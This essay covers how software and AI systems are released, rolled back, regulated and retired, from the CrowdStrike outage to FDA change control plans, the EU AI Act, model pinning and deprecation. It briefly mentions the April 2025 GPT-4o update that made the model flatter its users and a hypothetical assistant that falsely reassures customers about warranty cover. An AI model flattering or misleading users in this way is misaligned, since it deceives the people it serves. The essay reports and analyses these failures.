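In February 2024 a new version of the sensor added a way to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange messages. The feature's definition listed 21 fields that a pattern could match, but the code that fed the matching program supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed because all the tests put a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor didn't need to read the field. The first four sets of patterns, released in March and April, also had wildcards there, and they worked. CrowdStrike ran every new file through a checking program as well, but this program assumed that the sensor would receive the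 21 inputs in the definition, and it never fed the file to the part of the sensor that would have to read it.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July CrowdStrike released a new version of the file, Channel File 291, in which one pattern required a specific value in field 21. Sensors that received it tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike reversed the change 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. But many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services.

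CrowdStrike withdrew the bad file by sending the good content again with a later time stamp, much as a phone maker would have to. The correction protected machines that had been switched off, but many of those that had crashed couldn't receive it. The sensor starts before any program that a user opens, so when these machines restarted, they read the bad file and crashed again before they could download the new one. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to try restarting on a wired connection, which comes up considerably faster than wifi. If that failed, somebody had to start the machine in a recovery mode, find the file and delete it, following instructions like those in Microsoft's *KB5042421*. An encrypted disk might also need a recovery key. CrowdStrike had corrected the fault in 78 minutes, and it introduced automated repairs on 22 July. About 99% of sensors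 were back online by 29 July, ten days after the fault.

A phone with two slots recovers because its bootloader runs before the software that may fail. On the crashed computers, nothing that ran before the sensor could discard the new file. A staged release would still have limited the damage. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one machine in 1,000, about 8,500 would have crashed, and the crashes would have been easy to notice.

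The company corrected the number of fields and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. Its tests now have to try a specific value in every field. Pattern files go out in successive rings, with a waiting period in each, and customers can decide when to take them. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), by July 2025 customers could also pin their machines to one version of the content, and the sensor could detect repeated crashes and put the machine into safe mode automatically. Microsoft also changed Windows. According to its *Quick Machine Recovery in Windows*, a computer that fails to start several times because of a known, widespread fault can go online from its recovery mode and fetch a repair. These accounts come from the companies themselves.

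CrowdStrike had used staged release all along, but only for code. Other companies have made the same exception. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's review of recent outages, describes one at Cloudflare, a company that relays web traffic. In November 2025, a change to database permissions produced a bot-detection file too large for the program that read it. The program crashed, and the outage lasted nearly six hours.

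### Releasing a new version of an AI system

It is easy to make the same mistake with prompts, because they look like data. In paddo's judgement, most teams that build on a model release prompt and model changes without any of the safeguards they use for code. Those safeguards also work for prompts and models, with some adjustment.

Suppose the retailer wants to move its assistant to a newer model. Staff first set a limit for each quality they measure, then run both versions on a fixed set of test questions. Because the questions are only a sample, an unacceptable version can pass by chance. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* therefore calls a check statistically sound only if it accepts unacceptable versions no more often than an agreed rate, such as one time in 20.

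The next stage is shadow running, in which the new version receives a copy of each real question. Its answers go into a file for staff to examine, while customers see only the old version's answers. Staff learn how the new version handles questions that no tester would have invented, without its mistakes misleading customers. The new version's tools have to be dummies, or any refund it issued would pay out real money. Long conversations are also hard to shadow because the customer replies to what the old version wrote. After the first exchange, the new version is continuing a conversation that might have gone differently if the customer had seen its answers.

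The retailer then gives the new version to a small random share of customers and compares the results. According to paddo, the web-hosting company Vercel releases to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, with six hours at each stage, while Amazon starts on one machine and takes most of a week to release everywhere. Stripe, which processes payments, released new versions of its payment software 5,978 times in a year. Its system automatically withdrew 1,100 of them, or 18%, and the service stayed more than 99.999% reliable. Stripe has not disclosed how many withdrawals were false alarms, but a false alarm does little harm when users go back to a version that works.

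Six hours is long enough to notice crashes, but detecting an increase in wrong answers takes longer. Say the assistant holds 20,000 conversations a day and the new version gets 5% of them, or 1,000. The old version misstates the refund terms in 1% of conversations and the new one in 1.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the retailer needs about 4,800 conversations with the new version, which takes five days. If a rarer error doubles from one conversation in 10,000 to two, the retailer needs about 160,000 conversations, which takes more than five months. Both figures assume somebody grades every conversation correctly. Giving the new version a larger share would reveal the fault sooner but expose more customers to it.

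If the comparison goes badly, the retailer has to restore the rest of the old version along with the old model. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* defines a configuration as the code, the data, the rules for processing the data, the weights, the prompt and the computing environment, and treats a system's behaviour as a product of them all. To find the refund page, for example, the assistant uses a second, smaller model to turn every page and every question into a list of numbers, and fetches the page whose numbers are closest to the question's. If the release replaced this smaller model, staff also had to rebuild the search index, which holds the pages' numbers. If they then restore the old models but keep the new index, the system will compare unrelated numbers and fetch pages almost at random. Similarly, a new prompt may mention a tool that the old code lacks. The retailer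 therefore has to update and roll back the model, prompt, index and code together, for the same reason that The Update Framework has a snapshot role.

The facts in the index are an exception. If the retailer changed its refund policy on Tuesday and withdraws the release on Wednesday, restoring an index saved on Monday will bring back the old terms. Staff need to rebuild the index from the current pages using the old indexing method. A rollback also cannot recover refunds the assistant has paid or emails it has sent. Before the release, the retailer needs to write a procedure for correcting these.

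### Harms that a staged release misses

Staged release and a saved good version don't guarantee a quick recovery. Microsoft's Azure Front Door, a service that directs web traffic, had both when it failed for eight and a half hours in October 2025. According to paddo, valid customer settings processed by two versions of its control system had triggered a dormant bug, and no test had covered the two versions together. Staged release routinely runs old and new versions side by side for days.

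Slow harms are a bigger problem for AI. For weeks in the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. On 23 April Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes: a cut in reasoning effort to gain speed, a bug that discarded the model's earlier thinking, and an instruction to be less wordy, which made its code worse. The company had tested at least one of them internally for weeks and found no decline. It promised broader tests, longer waiting periods and gradual release for such changes. But paddo points out that releasing a change to 5% of users for six hours can't catch a problem that only surfaces in complaints three weeks later, and sees a similar failure in the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

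Waiting longer helps only if somebody measures the right thing. Suppose the retailer's new version tends to wrongly assure customers that the warranty covers their problem. Those customers leave satisfied and learn the truth months later, when they make a claim. A comparison of satisfaction scores would favour the new version, and an automatic rule would then release it to everyone. The comparison also leaves out people who never use the assistant, even if it harms them.

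Frequent updates can also hide a gradual decline. If each release lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and staff compare it only with the one before, they are unlikely to notice the drop, yet accuracy falls by five points over 25 releases. Comparing each release with the same old version would reveal the loss, provided the test questions still reflect what customers ask.

Constant change also prevents any version from building up a long record. If engineers changed the software in the fleet of 1,000 airliners every week, each version would fly only about 58,000 hours. A week without a failure would support only the claim that the software fails less than once per 19,000 hours, compared with less than once per million hours after a year without changes or failures.

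## The third view: approve the plan of future changes in advance

When a regulator examines a retrained model, it mostly asks the same questions as before about where the data came from, how the manufacturer tested the model, and how well the model had to perform. American and European law now lets a manufacturer answer these questions once, before the product goes on sale, and then release later versions that keep to those answers.

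### The case for agreeing on the tests first

Suppose a review takes three months and a manufacturer wants to retrain its model four times a year. One version or another would always be under review, and hospitals would always be using a model whose data was at least three months old. Many manufacturers would retrain less often, and their models would drift further. Under an agreed plan, the manufacturer can release each new version without waiting for a review, but it still runs the tests that a review would have required and keeps the results on file.

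The plan also fixes the pass mark before anyone has seen a result. A company that has spent months on a new version has a strong incentive to accept a slightly disappointing score. If a regulator has approved the pass mark, the company can't lower it without asking. A browser maker, by contrast, sets its own limits for a staged release and can change them during the release.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

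In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) lists three parts that a plan for an AI device should contain: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The August 2025 edition keeps the same three parts.

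The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The FDA wants only a limited number, each specific enough to test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving results for a group of patients on whom the manufacturer previously had too little data. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to make each change and whether every hospital will get the same version. Unlike EASA, the FDA will consider plans for models that keep learning in use, though it suggests limiting what these models may change automatically.

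The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers four subjects:

- Data: how the manufacturer will collect new examples, who will decide the right answer for each, and how it will keep the test examples away from the developers. Test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data.
- Retraining: which parts of the model may change, and what starts the process, such as a date, a certain amount of new data or a sign of drift.
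- Evaluation: the measurements, the statistical tests and the pass marks. The manufacturer compares each new version with the original as well as the latest one, to catch any gradual decline.
- Update procedure: how the new version will reach users, what the manufacturer will tell them, how it will watch for trouble, and when it will go back to the previous version.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and then of all of them together. Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination. For example, one retraining might make a model more sensitive to faint marks, while another change lets it accept images from a scanner that produces more accidental faint marks. Together they could give a radiologist a large number of false alarms.

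Some changes can't go into a plan. The device must keep its intended use, and in most cases it must also be for the same patients and conditions, because the FDA finds it hard to judge in advance whether a device would be safe for other patients or conditions. In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, a program helps doctors assess skin lesions from photographs, and its plan allows the manufacturer to add new smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard. A version that uses a heat-sensing camera, or one that patients use themselves, would need a new application.

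Manufacturers also need a new application if they make a change listed in the plan but use a method the plan doesn't describe. In another hypothetical case, a manufacturer's plan allows it to retrain a program that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrains the program but can't establish the right answers by the method in the protocol, so it uses a different one. A manufacturer that released such a version without permission could face seizure of the product or a court order.

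Many medical devices reach the American market because their makers show the FDA that they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device has a plan for future changes, the FDA requires a rival to compare its product with the version the agency reviewed, from before any changes under the plan. Otherwise a version that no regulator had examined could become the standard for the next product.

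### An invented example: retraining for a new X-ray machine

The FDA's guidance describes a hypothetical program that looks for misplaced feeding tubes in chest X-rays and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The guidance uses letters as placeholders for the percentages, so all the numbers that follow are invented.

The original program finds 92% of misplaced tubes on the machines it was built for. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain it for one new make of X-ray machine. Under the protocol, the manufacturer must test the new version on 2,000 images from the new machine, 400 of which show misplaced tubes, and on 1,000 images of misplaced tubes from the old machines. Three radiologists decide what each image shows. None of the images comes from a hospital that supplied training data.

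| Test | Limit in the plan | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced tubes found, new machine | 95% confidence interval must start at 88% or higher | 368 of 400 (92%), interval starts at about 89% | Pass |
| Correctly placed tubes not flagged, new machine | 95% confidence interval must start at 87% or higher | 1,440 of 1,600 (90%), interval starts at about 88% | Pass |
| Misplaced tubes found, old machines | At most 2 percentage points below the original version on the same images | 890 of 1,000 (89%), compared with 920 (92%) | Fail |

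The limits for the new machine apply to the bottom of the confidence interval so that a version can't pass because of a small, lucky sample. If the manufacturer had tested the version on only 100 misplaced tubes and it had found 92 of them, the interval would have started at about 85%, and the version would have failed.

The new version works well on the new machine but worse than before on the old ones, so the manufacturer must record the failure and can't release that version, though it may investigate the cause. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), a regulatory consultant's reading of the guidance, points out that only an "unresolvable failure" rules out a change. If a copying error had damaged the images from the old machines, the manufacturer could replace them and repeat the test. But if the model really has got worse, the manufacturer can't decide that three points is close enough, because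 raising the limit would change the plan and generally require a new application.

Another risk is that repeated attempts will let an unacceptable version pass by chance. Suppose the tests wrongly pass one unacceptable version in 20. If a manufacturer trains ten such versions and tests each on fresh images, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. Reusing the same images doesn't solve this, because developers gradually learn what is in them. The FDA asks manufacturers who intend to reuse test data how they will prevent this learning. A plan could also limit the number of attempts.

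Good results don't extend the plan's approval to new functions either. In the FDA's version of the case, the manufacturer also retrains the model to recognise a collapsed lung, which the model does as accurately as it finds misplaced tubes. The manufacturer still has to apply before adding that function.

### How widely manufacturers use plans

In its 2024 guidance, the FDA reported strong interest in plans and said that most of those it had reviewed were for devices using machine learning, but it gave no total. Anyone could count the approved plans from public documents, because the FDA names each one in the device's authorisation letter and expects the public summary to describe it.

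Wider use faces some practical obstacles. Baumhardt notes that a manufacturer can't introduce a plan through the Special 510(k), a shortened review for changes to a company's own device, although it can use that route to revise an existing plan. The FDA may also refuse a plan because of serious failings in the manufacturer's quality controls. If the two sides can't agree on a plan, the FDA may approve the device without it.

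According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the August 2025 edition also explains when a change still needs a new application and includes a decision flowchart. The six worked examples in the 2024 edition are all hypothetical, so they show how the FDA would classify a change but are not evidence that plans lead to better or safer devices.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

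The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to the systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure, and some safety components of products. Before sale, the provider (the company that supplies the system under its name) must put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that either affects whether the system meets those requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider had it assessed.

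Under Article 43(4) and Recital 128, a substantially modified system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. A change in such a system isn't substantial if the provider determined it in advance, assessed it and described it in the technical documentation. The definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan, so it also leaves room for planned retraining by the provider's staff.

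When a modified product has to be reassessed, the EU's general guide to product rules lets the manufacturer skip repeat tests of anything the modification doesn't affect, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation.

The European arrangement requires less outside review than the American one. The FDA reads a plan and can reject it. For hiring systems and most other uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body has to approve its planned changes beforehand, though an authority may examine them later. Outside bodies assess many products that already needed independent checks, such as medical devices.

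None of this has been fully tried. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to late 2027 or 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, acknowledges that technical standards and national arrangements for conformity assessment were late.

### Four changes to a hiring system

CERRE illustrates the uncertainty with the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. CERRE considers the change likely to be substantial if the personnel department starts using the system to judge employees for promotion, feeds it their attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. It is less clear whether four smaller changes would be substantial.

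| Change | Reason to call it routine | Reason to call it substantial |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the system for all its advertised jobs | The system has no new functions or data | The provider assessed it only for entry-level jobs |
| Staff retrain it on the latest 12 months of applications | The data is of the same kind as before | Accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
| Staff change how much each criterion counts and lower the score needed for the shortlist | The vendor supplied these settings, and the code stays the same | Different people reach the shortlist |
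| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one | The system's purpose stays the same | Its accuracy changes significantly |

A rule based on technical effort would fail because a change that takes little effort can affect applicants more than one that takes a lot. If staff change the settings to give more credit for unbroken employment, the system may rank applicants who took time off to care for children lower, even though nobody has changed the model. Retraining the model on a year of new applications takes far more computing but may alter the shortlist much less.

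A careful vendor could settle many of these cases in its initial assessment. It could test the system on every kind of job the retailer advertises, allow shortlist scores only within a tested range, and limit how far accuracy may differ between groups after retraining. The swapped model is harder to assess in advance. The vendor can specify tests for any replacement, but those tests may miss behaviour that the old model never showed, and the replacement's developer may disclose little about what it changed.

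CERRE describes the breadth of the assessment as a strategic choice for the vendor. A broad assessment costs more at the start, while a narrow one leaves more changes that need reassessment. Some of that work may fall on the customer, because anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under the Act. A personnel department, for example, could take on the legal duties of a software company by changing the system's settings.

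Staged releases raise a similar problem, because when the first customers receive an updated hiring system, an authority might treat this as either product testing or deployment of a modified system. If it counts as deployment, the vendor may need a new conformity assessment before it has the evidence the staged release was meant to provide. The Act separately allows testing of high-risk systems in real conditions, but this requires a registered test plan and the informed consent of the people involved.

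Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline. The Commission was still preparing them when CERRE wrote in June 2026. CERRE wants the Commission to publish examples of changes that do and don't count as substantial, as European medical regulators have done for software. The Commission has already drafted guidance with worked examples for the nearly identical term in the Cyber Resilience Act, although it covers only cybersecurity risks.

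CERRE also argues that routine updates should normally escape reassessment, so that providers don't avoid improving their systems. As a possible safeguard, it suggests checking periodically whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series, and they would benefit from a high threshold for substantial modification. But the paper's author takes sole responsibility for its conclusions, and the suggested check would add to companies' work.

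### A permitted update that harms other systems

CERRE's hospital case shows that a provider can follow a good plan and still cause harm. The hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B suggests doses of anaesthetic, with more cautious doses for patients whom A rates as high-risk. On the ward, System C monitors patients for signs that they are getting worse, and it raises the alarm sooner for those whom A rates as high-risk. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

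A's vendor retrains it on a larger and more recent group of patients, as its plan allows, and A becomes more accurate for elderly people. The vendors of B and C had validated their systems with A's old scores. The new scores may fall outside the range they tested, so C can get worse even though nobody has changed it.

For example, suppose the old version of A estimated that 200 elderly patients each had a 20% risk of serious trouble, when their true risk was 10%. C's designers set it to closely watch anyone with a score of 20% or more, so A's error put these patients under close watch. After the update, A correctly scores them at 10%, and C watches them less closely. If 20 of them deteriorate, and C catches 90% of such cases under close watch but 60% otherwise, it now misses eight patients instead of two.

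Every system may still comply with its own approval. A's plan covers the update, and the other vendors have made no changes to assess. In its guidance, the FDA partly addresses this problem by asking whether a manufacturer needs to test its program together with the other equipment that receives its output. But A's vendor may not know that a particular hospital passes its scores to C, or what threshold C uses there.

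The hospital is better placed to find the problem, if it is told about the update in time. It could run the new version of A alongside the old one for a few weeks, without using the new results in care, and see which patients C would treat differently. CERRE finds that the AI Act largely does not specify how companies in such a chain should notify each other of modifications. In addition to an approved plan for each system, the vendors and the hospital therefore need an agreement that covers notice of updates and tests of the connected systems.

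### Changes that nobody planned for

A plan covers only the changes its manufacturer foresaw. In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, a manufacturer retrains an intensive-care monitor and finds that it can now predict crises. The plan contains no test for predictions, so the manufacturer must submit a new application before it can advertise the ability. The same limit applies if a new disease produces symptoms that a model wasn't trained on and the model needs a new kind of input to handle them.

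Supporters can reply that unforeseen changes still get an ordinary review, and that regulators will have more time for them if they no longer have to review routine retraining. This reply is stronger if most changes are routine. New scanners and fresh data are easy to predict, but much software maintenance consists of enhancements, and a plan does not cover those that give a device a new use.

Manufacturers therefore have a reason to write plans as broadly as they can. A plan that allowed retraining on any suitable data as long as overall accuracy didn't fall would cover almost any change, including one that improved results for most patients but failed a small group. The FDA guards against this by demanding that plans be limited to a few specific changes, though it accepts that more thorough testing can justify a wider range.

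General-purpose models pose a more fundamental problem. CERRE observes that a system built to do almost anything has usually had no initial conformity assessment for a defined purpose, so there is no baseline to compare an update with. A company that builds a recruiting tool on such a model can supply one, because it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and defines what the tool is for. It can then test every new version of the underlying model against the same limits.

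The solution works less well if the company gives all its employees a general assistant. Personnel staff may use it to summarise applications, and then to compare candidates, without anyone deciding to introduce a hiring system. The supplier may later let the assistant plan tasks and use other software, so that it does some of this work unprompted. No practical list of tests could cover everything employees might ask of it, and CERRE thinks the Act's rule on changes of purpose fits such systems poorly.

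A company can still use the method voluntarily for tasks it knows about. The retailer with the customer-service assistant could decide now that any new model must state the refund terms correctly in at least 995 of 1,000 test conversations. Its staff would have a standard ready when the next model arrives, but they could quietly lower the number to 990 because no regulator or contract would hold them to it.

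## The fourth view: let owners service, replace and keep the parts

Under the first three views, a manufacturer or an authority decides when a system changes. Supporters of the fourth view want to give the people who depend on the system more say in that decision. They think an owner should be able to repair the system or hire someone else to, choose when it changes, and keep a version that works.

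### Why the user should decide

Suppose a supplier updates a model that 10,000 businesses rent, and the update improves it for 9,900 of them. The supplier's measurements will show a success, and probably only the other 100 businesses can discover that the update failed for them, because the supplier has never seen their documents or their customers' questions. If they can stay on the old version, the failure does them little harm, and everyone else can still update immediately.

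Customers can also time changes around their own work, which a supplier with thousands of customers can't do for them. A shop doesn't want a new assistant in the week before Christmas, and a scientist halfway through an experiment needs to finish it with the same model.

A supplier also tends to lose interest in a product once sales end, and it may close or change hands while people still rely on the product. If nobody else can do the repair, the supplier can charge what it likes. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission sued the tractor maker John Deere, alleging that farmers had to use the company's dealers for some repairs, and pay more, because it gave its full repair software only to those dealers. Owners who don't do their own repairs can benefit from wider access too, as most drivers do when an independent garage is able to fix their car.

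### Boxes, telescopes and phones

In aviation, a line-replaceable unit is a part that a technician can swap on the spot. A good one is self-contained and has a standard interface and a built-in test. Many of an airliner's electronic boxes come in standard sizes, slide into a rack and connect through a plug at the back. Each box checks its own circuits and reports faults, so the mechanic knows which one to remove. These tests are imperfect, and workshops regularly find nothing wrong with a box that a mechanic has removed.

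The Hubble Space Telescope shows how much this kind of design can save. After its launch in 1990, astronomers found that its main mirror was slightly the wrong shape and blurred every image. Nobody could replace the mirror in orbit, but the instruments sat in standard bays behind doors that an astronaut could open. In December 1993, a shuttle crew installed a new camera and a set of small mirrors that corrected the blur. Four more crews visited by 2009. One replaced all six gyroscopes in 1999, a month after the fourth gyroscope failure had stopped the telescope's observations. On the last visit, astronauts also repaired an instrument that was not designed to be opened in space, removing more than 100 small screws to reach one circuit board.

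A replaceable part is useful only while somebody supplies replacements and a way to fit them. Servicing Hubble required the space shuttle, and nobody has been able to reach the telescope since the last shuttle flight in 2011. In June 2024 NASA began operating it on a single gyroscope to save the other one that still worked.

EU law now tries to secure that supply for phones and tablets. Since June 2025, Regulation 2023/1670 has required manufacturers to supply important spare parts for seven years after they stop selling a model, and to deliver them within five to ten working days. Manufacturers must also provide professional repairers with any software they need to make a new part work. The regulation requires free operating system updates for at least five years after sales end, but its wording binds manufacturers only if they provide updates at all, so a company that releases no updates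 can argue that it has no obligation to.

Directive 2024/1799, which EU countries had to apply from 31 July 2026, requires manufacturers of listed products, such as phones and washing machines, to repair them free or at a reasonable price if a consumer asks, even after the guarantee has run out. The manufacturer may not use contract terms, hardware or software to obstruct repairs by others unless it has a legitimate reason, such as protecting intellectual property. Under EU rules for washing machines, an update may not worsen the machine's declared energy use without the owner's explicit consent, and refusing an update may not change how the machine performs. A retailer that rents a language model has none of these rights, because they cover only listed physical goods.

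### What an owner can service in an AI system

The retailer can already change its customer-service assistant's documents, prompt, filters and tools without asking anybody. A filter compensates for a fault in a part the retailer can't change, much as Hubble's corrective mirrors compensated for a flaw in a main mirror that astronauts couldn't replace.

An adapter gives the owner some influence over the weights themselves. In the common design, called low-rank adaptation, engineers leave a table of weights W as it is and train two thin tables, B and A, whose product they add to it:

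W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. The owner can store the adapter as a small file, and removing it restores the original model exactly. But the adapter works only with the model it was trained on.

Suppliers have been withdrawing this option, so owners who want parts that last have to keep them on their own systems. In May 2025, Google stopped letting customers tune models through its Gemini API, the service through which programmers' software calls its models. OpenAI will stop its remaining self-serve customers from training new versions of its models on 6 January 2027, and it switches off existing versions when it retires the models they are built on. It also plans to close two services that store customers' prompts and run their tests on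 30 November 2026, and has told customers to move the prompts into their own code.

Models even have something like a standard interface. Since November 2024, programmers have been able to call Google's Gemini models through software written for OpenAI's. But the interface can change. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a version of its API dated October 2026 rejects three settings, including "temperature", which controls how much the answers vary. Compatibility also guarantees less than it does on an aircraft. Two flight computers with the same part number do the same job in the same way, but two language models that accept the same messages may handle the same refund question differently.

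The owner has two ways to keep a version that works. The first is version pinning, which means naming one dated version of a model in the application so that it doesn't switch to the supplier's newer versions. Pinning costs nothing but lasts only as long as the supplier serves that version. The second is for the owner to run its own copy, which is possible if the developer has published the weights for download. The owner can run the copy for as long as it likes, but it has to pay for the machines, and no supplier can correct the copy.

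### Changing anything changes everything

Sculley and colleagues at Google gave the main technical objection to this picture in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They argued that a learned system mixes its inputs together, so nobody can improve one part in isolation. They called this entanglement and summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The principle applies to the inputs, the choice of training data, the training settings and nearly anything else an engineer can adjust.

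Suppose, for example, that the retailer scores each refund claim for possible fraud as 2 × (number of past refunds) + 3 × (their total value), with both inputs on a common scale and a correlation of 0.8 between them. The retailer then stops recording the total value and retrains the score without it. The number of past refunds now also serves as a proxy for total value, so its weight rises from 2 to 2 + 0.8 × 3, or 4.4. Customers who return many cheap items get much higher fraud scores, although nobody meant to treat them differently.

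Sculley and colleagues considered dividing a system into separate models and combining their results. This works if the problem divides naturally, but they warned that improving one model can make the combination worse. Suppose two filters check the assistant's answers, and each misses 10% of the bad ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of bad answers get past both. The retailer then replaces the first filter with one that misses only 5%, but the second filter misses all of those too. Now 5% of bad answers get through, five times as many as before, even though the new filter misses half as many as the old one.

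The objection is right about swapping parts one at a time, and the retailer should test the whole assistant after changing any of them. But a supplier's update is also a change. If changing one part affects all the others, a customer whose combination of model, prompt and filters works has a good reason to refuse a new model until it has tested them all together. So although entanglement weakens the case for replaceable parts, it strengthens the case for pinning.

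### What happens when a supplier retires a model

Pinning stops working when the supplier retires the old model, because requests to it then fail. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examines how developers respond. Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for changes recorded between 2024 and September 2026 that moved an application off a model or service that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google was retiring. Of 22,555 candidates, 5,139 matched an official retirement, and 3,933 of those involved a model or service that the supplier had already shut down. Two people checked 300 of the matches by hand and found that only 62% were genuine migrations, so Kim adjusted the results to account for the false matches.

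An estimated 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date, and the median migration was 39 days late. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones. Experience did not seem to help either. The 85 projects that went through more than one retirement were late 73% of the time both at first and afterwards, though they fixed the later ones sooner.

A late migration doesn't always mean that users met a broken application. Among the genuine late migrations, the checkers classed 40% as repairs to a working service, 45% as planned changes that mentioned no breakage, and 14% as tidying of model lists. The method probably undercounts developers who moved promptly, because it leaves out anyone who moved more than 30 days before the retirement was announced and misses those who changed models without naming the old one in their notes.

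The checkers found breakage in 63% of late migrations from Anthropic's models, 29% of those from Google's and 19% of those from OpenAI's. The failure was usually obvious, but in about 8% of genuine migrations the application hid the error. One program that identified dog breeds caught the error message and answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

The repairs were mostly small, with a median of two files changed and 14 lines added. They were larger when developers had fitted more parts around the model.

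| Kind of application | Median files changed | Median lines added | Share after shutdown (unadjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 2 | 6 | 73% |
| Uses tools or acts as an agent | 5 | 63 | 72% |
| Retrieves documents | 7 | 155 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 | 65% |

Fine-tuned applications needed the most work because their extra training was useless on a different model. These figures count only code. In 94% of migrations, developers had written the model's name into the program, so the typical repair was to replace that name with another. Only 4.5% of the matched changes mentioned any kind of test suite. Given entanglement, many of these applications probably behave differently now, but hardly anyone measured whether they do.

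Developers sometimes protect themselves with a layer of software that can pass requests to any of several models. Only 3% of the migrations were in code that already had such a layer, and they were no more likely to be on time than the rest. The median migration added 20 lines with a layer and eight without, which doesn't support Kim's argument that the layer makes the repair smaller. Simple applications rarely have a layer, which may explain the difference.

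The study's main recommendation is longer notice. Developers were late in 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models, which came with 60 to 114 days' notice, but in only 13% of migrations from OpenAI's Assistants API, which came with a year's notice. The 13% is likely to rise, because OpenAI shut the API down on 26 August 2026 and the data covers only about five weeks after that. In the study as a whole, only 27% of late repairs arrived within a month. If the same pattern holds for the Assistants API, more than a third of its migrations will eventually count as late, which would still be far better than 89%. But the length of notice can't be the only cause, because developers were late in 97% of migrations from one of OpenAI's preview models despite six months' notice.

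### How much notice suppliers give

Suppliers set their own notice periods, which differ widely. The table compares the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, Google's *Gemini deprecations*, and the terms of two cloud providers that host models, Microsoft and Google Cloud.

| Supplier | Stated policy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models, three for specialised and image models, and as little as two weeks for previews |
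| Anthropic | At least 60 days; it lists most current models as staying for at least a year after release |
| Google, Gemini API | Lists the earliest possible shutdown date for some models and promises advance notice of the exact one |
| Microsoft | Sets retirement for 18 months after launch, and limits a model to existing customers after 12 |
| Google Cloud | Announces a date once the next stable version is out, and blocks new access a month before it |

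Practice doesn't always match policy. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave its API on 14 January 2027, which gave three months' notice for models that customers would reasonably take to be generally available. OpenAI allows itself shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it gave no such reason when it listed the dates. It also says some customers may be able to keep a model past its shutdown by paying for dedicated machines.

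Google has begun to handle retirement differently. On 8 October 2026, according to its release notes, Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, eight weeks after making it generally available, and began sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The notes contained no earlier warning. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's announcements, includes another case. On 18 September Google had said its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay until further notice. On 2 November it deprecated two of them, and from 1 December it sent their requests to newer models at the newer models' prices.

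Rerouting would have kept many of Kim's broken applications running, but it defeats the purpose of pinning. A retailer that pinned Gemini 3.7 Flash because that version passed its refund tests now gets answers from a model it may never have tested, with no error message. Rerouting is probably better for a hobby project, but for a system that people have validated for a particular job, a clear failure is safer, provided someone is watching for it.

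A newer model isn't always good enough, either. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, one developer wrote that a preview model facing shutdown was the only one that could reliably do a certain task in an app, and that the newer Gemini 3 Flash invented answers 90% of the time on that task. This is one person's account, and the app depended on a preview. Still, Google gave only three weeks' notice of the shutdown, which left little time to find another model.

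### Whether a pinned version stays the same

A customer who pins a version also has to trust the supplier not to alter it. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what outsiders can check, using public documents and ordinary API access to score nine developers that sell access to their own models and seven companies that host other developers' models. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see without public disclosure. New weights, a revised filter or a different rule for choosing which model answers can each cause one.

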